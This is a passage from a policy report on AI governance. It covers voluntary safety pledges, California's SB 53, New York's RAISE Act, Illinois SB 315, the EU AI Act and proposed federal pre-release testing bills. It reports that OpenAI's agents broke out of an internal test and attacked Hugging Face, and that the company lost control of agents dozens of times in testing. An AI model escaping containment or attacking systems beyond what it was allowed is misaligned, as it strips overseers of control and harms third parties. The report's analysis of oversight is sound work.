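King and Lenox stressed the lack of sanctions and suggested that "informed outsiders" might be needed to impose them. They cited nuclear power, where the industry's own safety body twice gave its findings on a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The carmakers faced no such penalty and still kept their promise, but they did have informed outsiders. NHTSA and IIHS published each company's figures, so anyone could see that Ford was at 2 percent and Audi at 73.

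The two products also differ in what buyers can observe. Segerson's food safety paper distinguishes goods whose safety buyers can check before purchase from goods whose safety they cannot judge even after use. A car buyer can find out whether a car has automatic brakes, but a paint buyer cannot tell how much the factory polluted, and the people harmed by the pollution may never buy the paint. AI models are closer to paint in this respect. Few customers can tell whether a company has tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and most victims of an attack would not be customers.

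### AI promises after January 2025

Trump's return to office should have sharply lowered the probability of federal AI regulation. If the threat of regulation were the only reason companies kept their promises, they would have dropped the most expensive ones and perhaps some cheaper ones.

Some later events are consistent with this. Google was late with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which could have cost it more than almost any other promise it had made. But Anthropic had begun to loosen that promise before the 2024 election, and companies were already keeping the White House pledges unevenly under Biden, so some of the later lapses may have had little to do with the change of president.

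The testing agreements fit much less well unless B is included. Anthropic and OpenAI kept giving the testing center unreleased models after a federal law became less likely. This probably burdened them little, since the center had only about a week with some models, and OpenAI's March proposal shows that it expected to gain from the arrangement. State bills still posed some threat of regulation, too. Under Lyon and Maxwell's model, the companies may also have made a modest effort because it was enough to discourage a campaign for stronger rules.

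### AI promises after mid-2026

When the administration became worried about hacking in the spring of 2026, p presumably rose, so we would expect companies to have accepted more. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June, and in September six companies promised to hire outside auditors.

But on the day those six companies signed the accord, Trump promised not to limit AI development, which would seem to remove the threat. The companies may have signed anyway because the government can act without a new law, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Suppose a company sees a 5 percent chance each year that officials will force its main product off the market for three weeks, at a cost of $500 million a week. The expected loss is $75 million a year, more than the regulation in the earlier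 example would cost after the election. That gives the company a reason to cooperate only if doing so makes such an order less likely. Anthropic already had a testing agreement in June, and it did not prevent the restrictions.

Fleckinger and Glachant suggest another explanation. In their model, when a company improves voluntarily, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed. That would give companies a reason to act before the threat of a law becomes serious, and it is consistent with Zuckerberg having drafted the accord himself.

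The model is a poorer fit for companies that say they want regulation. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, and Amodei wants laws that bind every frontier developer. A company that already pays for extensive testing may gain from a law that makes its rivals pay too. Its R could be small or negative, and threatening it with such a law would then achieve nothing. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model, apparently without a government request, is also hard to explain as a response to a threat.

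### Too few companies and too few elections

Any explanation based on this record relies on about six leading American companies and two policy changes, one in January 2025 and one in the spring of 2026. King and Lenox had ten years of data on about 1,500 companies, and one of their main results still became uncertain when they allowed for differences between companies.

Between the two turns, models also became far more capable, competition intensified and California passed its own law. Any of these could have changed what companies were willing to do.

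Nobody can observe p directly, either. If researchers infer that the threat was high because companies cooperated, they cannot use the threat to explain the cooperation. B causes a similar problem, because a large enough private benefit could explain any promise that survives. To avoid this, researchers would need to estimate p and B before seeing what companies do, perhaps from forecasts of whether particular bills will pass and from the value of the contracts at stake.

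Comparing promises within one company provides limited evidence that companies are more likely to keep promises that demand less of them. Under the same administration, Anthropic kept its promise to share models, which was easy to keep, and dropped its more demanding promise to pause.

The change in 2025 is better evidence of why companies keep their promises than the one in 2026. In 2025, models became more dangerous and testing continued even though the threat of federal regulation fell, so something other than that threat must have kept the testing going. In 2026, political pressure and the models' hacking ability both increased, and either could have led companies to promise more.

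## Laws that already bind frontier developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made parts of the voluntary pledges legally binding. California's law and most of the EU's rules for general-purpose models are already in force, and New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. A new president or prime minister cannot repeal any of them alone, but legislators can weaken or postpone them, and officials can decline to enforce them.

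### Four laws compared

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024 and regulates many kinds of AI, but the table covers only its duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models.

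The American entries draw mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Same thresholds | Closely follows California and New York | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
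| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework and reports on models | A safety framework | A summary of training data |
| What they report to officials | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; risks from internal use of models | Serious incidents within 72 hours; who owns the company | Safety incidents | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; risk assessments on request |
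| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
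| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

California enacted the training threshold from Biden's executive order, 10²⁶ operations, eight months after Trump revoked the order. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, so a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips that would take 145 days to reach California's threshold would reach the EU's in about two weeks.

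The fines differ far more. Because California's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a company's annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. A company with revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in 26 minutes. Europe could fine that company up to $600 million:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

Of the three states, only Illinois requires companies to have an independent third party audit their compliance with the law each year. This requirement could help the White House accord's promise of outside auditors survive, since most of the companies that signed the accord are probably large enough to need an auditor in Illinois anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the state strengthened whistleblowers' internal reporting channels and barred its cities from regulating AI.

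New York's advantage is a new office that can write rules and has its own funding. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers will share the cost of administering the disclosure duties. A future legislature could still cut the office's funding, but that would save taxpayers little.

The European law gives officials the most power. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if the risk is serious enough, order a company to withdraw it from the European market. None of the three states gives its officials comparable power to examine a model. But the AI Office's power is mainly for investigating models already on the market, and it does not guarantee a test before each release.

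A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the European duties. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model, to use outside evaluators in most cases, and to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that leaves the code must still comply with the act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does, which makes the code more durable than the American pledges of 2023.

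### How a promise made in Seoul became a duty in California

Companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish a safety framework, and 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025. In January 2026, SB 53 began requiring every large frontier developer to publish one.

California's law has many of the same requirements. A company must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses, how it protects model weights and how it involves outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

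California's main addition to the Seoul commitments is a penalty. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the grounds for a fine, which include failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement and failing to comply with one's own framework. A company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment under the Seoul text, but California can fine it up to $1 million per violation.

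This gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A cautious lawyer would advise a company to write a short framework with few firm commitments and put its more ambitious plans in another document. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a legal compliance framework separate from their main safety policy. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it changed the main policy, so the law gave California little basis to object. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a new version and an explanation.

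SB 53 also omits two important parts of the voluntary arrangements. It does not require a company to stop if it cannot make a model safe, as the Seoul signatories promised to do, or to let government scientists test a model before release. A developer must report whether outsiders took part in its risk assessment, but it can lawfully report that none did.

The revenue threshold excludes some companies too. As of December 2025, eight Seoul signatories had not published the promised framework. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and the other six had published nothing. Most of those six probably have too little revenue for SB 53's main duties to apply. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature noted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be needed.

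### What happened in SB 53's first year

Less than six weeks after California's new AI safety law took effect, the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a violation. It said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The group's next complaint was easier for outsiders to check. In the legal framework it published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6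 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra at the highest risk level for cyberattacks. This answer is reasonable on cyberattacks but weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, and then the dispute would be over whether it had to publish them. SB 53 requires the report on each new model to summarize the company's catastrophic-risk assessments, so keeping them entirely private would also be hard to defend.

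If a court accepted that all three releases broke the law and imposed the maximum fine once for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, in the most serious incident of the year. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California's SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and no one did. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrower coverage a mistake. He had wanted broader legislation, but Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, wrote that the attack was reportable in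 Europe but warned that future ones might not be.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, then sued on November 16.

Bonta relied at least partly on much older laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had misled the public by saying it tested such models in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI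 admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The suit also matters for voluntary commitments. California's voters elect their attorney general, who can therefore pursue misleading claims about safety even if the president's appointees at the Federal Trade Commission do not. Attorneys general of both parties have used such powers. Bonta is a Democrat, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

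### Whether anyone can check

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. According to the guide, legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies then check the companies' claims.

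Critics doubt that the state can check whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year partly supports this. A small nonprofit made the best-known allegations from published documents, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it.

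California gets some information that the public does not. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The office has no power to test the models to check these assessments. Singer and colleagues also concluded that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

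Some contributors to the Carnegie guide have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well, but several now work for organizations that the law affects. An audit of companies' compliance would need to be more independent of both the companies and the state, and nobody has published one.

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on serious incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The report will contain only anonymized totals, so readers may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies had them.

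### Concessions before signature

Politicians can weaken a law before it takes effect, as New York's did twice. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul pressed for much lower amounts, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the resulting stakes "modest". She signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law more closely. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

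The final fines in New York's RAISE Act are a tenth of the original ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* found that the final law also omits the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's.

California's legislators had made a similar concession. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rule, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions, and they take effect only if legislators pass them. This protects companies from an attorney general who wants to extend the law, but the definitions may fall behind the technology.

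Concessions in one state do not bind other states. Illinois required outside audits a few months after New York had dropped them. But Illinois gave companies until January 1, 2028, to comply with the audit requirement and the duty to have a framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That leaves opponents more than a year to seek a repeal or a further delay.

### Europe's digital omnibus

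The European Union has already postponed part of its AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once, and the AI part took effect on July 27, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the deadline to comply with the act's rules on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Makers of medical devices, machinery and other regulated products that contain AI have until August 2028.

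The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The AI Office gained its full investigation and enforcement powers on August 2, as planned, and the omnibus expanded its role. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL warned its members not to mistake the postponements for a general slowdown in enforcement.

One delay affected a 2023 promise to label AI-generated sound and images. The European act makes this labeling a legal duty and extends it to text. The omnibus postponed the duty by four months for systems already on the market before August 2026. These systems had until December 2, 2026, to comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, and the duty is now in force for them.

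To postpone the dates, the Commission needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. A change of government in one country could not have produced the postponements. The process took about eight months, and anyone could read the new dates before they took effect.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

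On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI in their own ways. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. Agencies were to consider withholding some federal grants from states with such laws, and White House advisers were to draft a national standard for Congress.

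The order could not preempt state laws by itself, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorized. The state laws remained in force while the government looked for ways to challenge them.

The order did not stop the states either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. But the threat may have influenced what legislators were willing to pass. New York's final law applies only to models developed or operated in the state, which MultiState noted might help it survive a legal challenge.

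The court fight has centered on Colorado, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from October 2026. Colorado's law, passed in 2024, covers discrimination by AI systems, not frontier safety, so a ruling against it might not affect SB 53 much. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

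A challenge to SB 53 would probably argue either that the state is burdening interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves mainly to Congress, or that it is forcing companies to speak. The first argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the pork came from elsewhere. The second is more promising for the companies. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. SB 53 also makes companies publish their policies, but those policies concern physical dangers rather than opinions, and a court might well treat that differently.

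### Preemption in Congress

Congress could override all three state laws at once, and supporters of preemption have repeatedly pushed for this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Another attempt failed before Trump issued his December order.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

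If a three-year bar on state enforcement took effect in early 2027 and covered frontier safety, it would last until early 2030. New York would have enforced its law for a few weeks at most, and Illinois would have to wait two years longer than planned for its first audits. A new president would take office in January 2029, while states still could not enforce their laws. From then until the bar ended, what companies had to do would depend on the duties in the federal law and on how willing that president was to enforce them.

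Barmann noted that a broad AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The Democrats' gains in that month's elections have changed the politics. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain for now, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. Democrats may agree to preempt state laws in return for strong enough federal duties, so their gains do not necessarily protect the state laws.

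### The case against leaving it to the states

The usual objection to state laws is the burden of complying with many of them. Each state can define an incident differently, require a different document and set a different deadline. If a company discovers a problem on March 1 and concludes on March 4 that it is serious enough to report, New York must have the report by March 7 and California by March 16. Complying with fifty sets of rules could take up much of the time of the people who would otherwise be fixing the problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as part of an "emerging patchwork".

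So far only three states have laws on frontier models, and the laws are so similar that a company can write one framework for all three and follow the shortest deadline everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Legislators estimate that these states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), which means few large developers could avoid the laws. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford the extra paperwork. The law firm Davis Polk explains that New York's new office can also accept compliance with federal laws or guidance as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting requirements.

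The objection is stronger as a warning about the future, because a fourth state could use a different template. Most of the hundreds of state AI bills that companies complain about deal with other subjects, such as chatbots or hiring. The single federal law that some companies want would be simpler, but Congress has not passed one, and preempting state laws without creating a federal duty would leave companies with nothing to comply with.

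The other serious objection is that states lack expertise. Attorneys general are used to cases about fraud and pollution, and state officials do not have the classified knowledge that federal testers use to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. California has started to respond. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These people can probably tell whether a company followed its own framework, which mostly means comparing documents and records, but they would have much more trouble judging whether the framework was good enough. The states have so far avoided that question by letting companies write the frameworks themselves.

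### How hard a statute is to undo

Anthropic took the White House pledges off its website without announcing it, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. By contrast, the European Union needed eight months and the agreement of two legislative bodies just to postpone some of its AI rules. Opponents of the state laws have had the support of the president and much of the industry, but after a year and a half they have not got Congress to override those laws. Doing so would usually take 60 of the 100 senators, which means votes from both parties.

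California will provide another test in January 2027, when term limits force Newsom out of office. SB 53 will stay in force unless majorities in both houses of the legislature vote to repeal it and the new governor signs the repeal. As long as it does, companies will have to keep publishing their frameworks.

Enforcement is much easier to stop. An attorney general who loses interest in SB 53 can stop enforcing it without repealing anything or explaining the decision, and ordinary citizens cannot sue under the law instead. The published frameworks would still be useful, because journalists and watchdogs could compare them with what companies do, and other states could sue over misleading claims. But a company that did not expect the attorney general to sue could treat its framework much as it treated its Seoul promises.

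## What a federal law guaranteeing government testing would need

No American law requires an AI company to let government scientists test a model before release. The US testing center depends on agreements that companies can leave, and the three states with frontier AI laws require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits. Since 2025 members of Congress have written several bills that would make testing mandatory, but none has passed.

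Federal law already has a working system of this kind for mergers, and it has lasted through nine changes of president. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents, but they must persuade a judge to stop the deal. If they do nothing, the companies can merge when the time runs out. The filings stay confidential, and a company that skips the procedure risks a fine for every day it is in breach.

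A law on frontier models would need most of the same parts, as well as a laboratory and the money to run it.

### Which models the law covers

The law would need to define clearly which models companies must submit for testing. Under the secret framework of August 2026, companies have to guess which models the government wants to see. Vague definitions also let companies exempt themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, and companies would argue harder for exemptions if they faced fines.

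Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would define covered models by the computing power used to train them. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would define them by capability. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in July, covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. A new board inside NIST would develop the tests for that performance.

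A model's capabilities are a better guide to its danger than computing power is, but a law that used capabilities to decide which models to test would require testing them first. The law could instead use computing power to decide which models get a quick screening, and the screening results to decide which get a full examination. Officials would also need the power to change the thresholds, a power California's legislators kept for themselves.

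A definition in the law may not make clear what the law covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

The definition also has to apply early enough. Warner's July bill applies when a company introduces a model "into interstate or foreign commerce", which might be too late to cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

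### What the company hands over

The companies' agreements with the testing center are unpublished, so outsiders do not know what access they guarantee. Warner's July bill specifies that a company must give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. Testers with the weights can remove the model's safeguards themselves, without relying on the company to supply a version without them.

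In return for guaranteed testing, companies would want stronger protection than the June order's promise of confidentiality, which they cannot enforce in court. It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but prosecuting them would not recover stolen model weights. Warner's bill would add security clearances for the board, closed meetings and a conflict-of-interest policy. It would also open the NSA's test facility to operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers. These groups have good reason to see how a new model affects their systems, but each added group increases the risk of a leak.

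Having testers work inside the company would be safer, because the weights would never leave. Three House members, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, proposed this in a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under the draft, government evaluators embedded in AI companies would test models before internal as well as public use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

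### A testing body and its budget

Congress still has not passed a law establishing the testing center. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to do so, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Senators introduced a bill with the same name in February 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

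The NSA's AI Security Center is better protected. Congress wrote it into the intelligence section of the annual defense law in December 2024, a month before Biden left office, so Trump could not abolish it by revoking an order. Warner's July bill would send new models to this center, which would save the time needed to set up a new body. But the NSA is an intelligence agency with far more expertise in hacking than in biology, and it publishes much less than NIST traditionally has.

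The bill also shows why Congress should avoid making laws depend on executive orders. It directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked 18 months earlier.

A testing requirement would achieve little if the testers could not afford to carry it out. The center has $10 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would write the center into law and authorize $300 million for it, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. Over the three years the draft covers, that averages $100 million a year, ten times the center's present budget. Congress would still have to provide the money through separate legislation, normally every year.

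The law could instead fund testing through fees on AI companies. Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products since 1992, and merging companies pay a fee when they file for antitrust review. An AI company that spends billions of dollars on a model could easily afford a fee of a few million. But an agency may come to see the companies that pay it as its customers.

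### When the government runs out of time

Warner's July bill sets a starting date for access but does not define an end to the process, so in practice a company could go ahead with a release before testing was finished. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that a release would not depend on the NSA completing its tests, and that the bill does not cover what happens if 21 days are too few.

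The workload could be considerable. Suppose that five companies each release six covered models a year. The average number of models under review at any time is the number of models per day multiplied by the length of a review:

30 ÷ 365 × 21 days ≈ 1.7 models

30 ÷ 365 × 45 days ≈ 3.7 models

Releases tend to bunch together because companies respond to each other's, so the testers might have six or seven to evaluate at once. The center has averaged about two evaluations a month, some of them small.

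The Institute for Security and Technology examined a similar proposal, in which the center must evaluate each model but cannot block its release, and the developer can release the model if the center misses the deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement "binds in proportion to" the center's capacity. A president who disliked the law could weaken it just by leaving the center understaffed.

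Congress could reverse this by forbidding release until the government approves, as it does for new drugs. An understaffed center would then delay companies' releases, and they would lobby to expand it. Drug companies accepted fees in 1992 largely because slow reviews were costing them sales. But until the new staff arrived, a small office could delay releases across the industry. As a compromise, the law could allow release after a fixed period unless officials identify a specific danger, with one short extension for difficult cases.

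### When a model fails

Under Warner's July bill, a company could still release a model whose safeguards had failed a test, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The NSA would share guidance "to inform voluntary vendor actions", and the fines would apply only to a company that withholds access. They start at $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $36.5 million in 16 hours. The company would get seven days' notice and could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and handing it over in that time.

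The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is tougher. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start a mandatory testing program, and companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. For the same company, a year of penalties at $1 million a day would equal about 1.8 percent of annual revenue.

Fines may not deter a company that expects a model to earn billions, so several later bills would let officials block a release. Officials would then need a standard for deciding which models fail, because "unsafe" could mean that a model can help with a cyberattack, as most capable models can, or that its safeguards are worse than those of competing models. Instead of blocking a release, officials could require the company to fix a particular flaw or limit the release to vetted customers.

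### Review by a court

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company had to negotiate to get the restrictions lifted. A law could require the government to give written reasons for such restrictions and let a company challenge them quickly before a judge.

The law would need to specify who has to go to court when officials want to block a model. If officials can block it without a judge's order, the company would have to sue, and may win long after the model has stopped being competitive. If they need an order first, as with mergers, a dangerous model could be on sale before the hearing. Congress could let officials block a model for two or three weeks on their own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, though the company's lawyers would need clearances to respond to it.

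### How the bills compare

| Bill | Who tests or evaluates | Power over release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Energy Department | Fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply | No vote in the Commerce Committee |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act (July 2026) | NSA, from 21 days before release | None; fines for withholding access | No vote |
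| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft (September 2026) | In dispute | Government may block, subject to court challenge | No published text |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill (September 2026) | Board in the Commerce Department, with access from 45 days before release | Enforceable technical standards | Blocked on September 29 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organizations | Government may block | Proposed by Trahan |
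| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No release without approval | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary may block | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

None of these proposals has a published text that combines a statutory body, guaranteed funding, a deadline for the government and a right of appeal. Warner's July bill has strong provisions for access but weak ones for what happens afterward. The senators' draft reportedly includes a power to block and a right to sue, but the senators had not agreed on who should do the testing.

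The House proposals became stricter over six months. The June discussion draft included published safety frameworks and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). In July, the first FRONTIER Act called for an annual independent audit and a public registry of large developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It would also cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours and require a yearly check of auditors' independence, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Trahan's revised version adds the power to block. Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

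Other bills would not require government testing. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Two Democratic and two Republican senators proposed disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

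### September 2026 in the Senate

Early that month, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal took the opportunity to ask for a vote on their year-old bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the elections.

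Semafor described another bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its authors were Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. The senators were considering a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies had taken reasonable precautions. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

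By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that committee work would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Under the bill, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set binding standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

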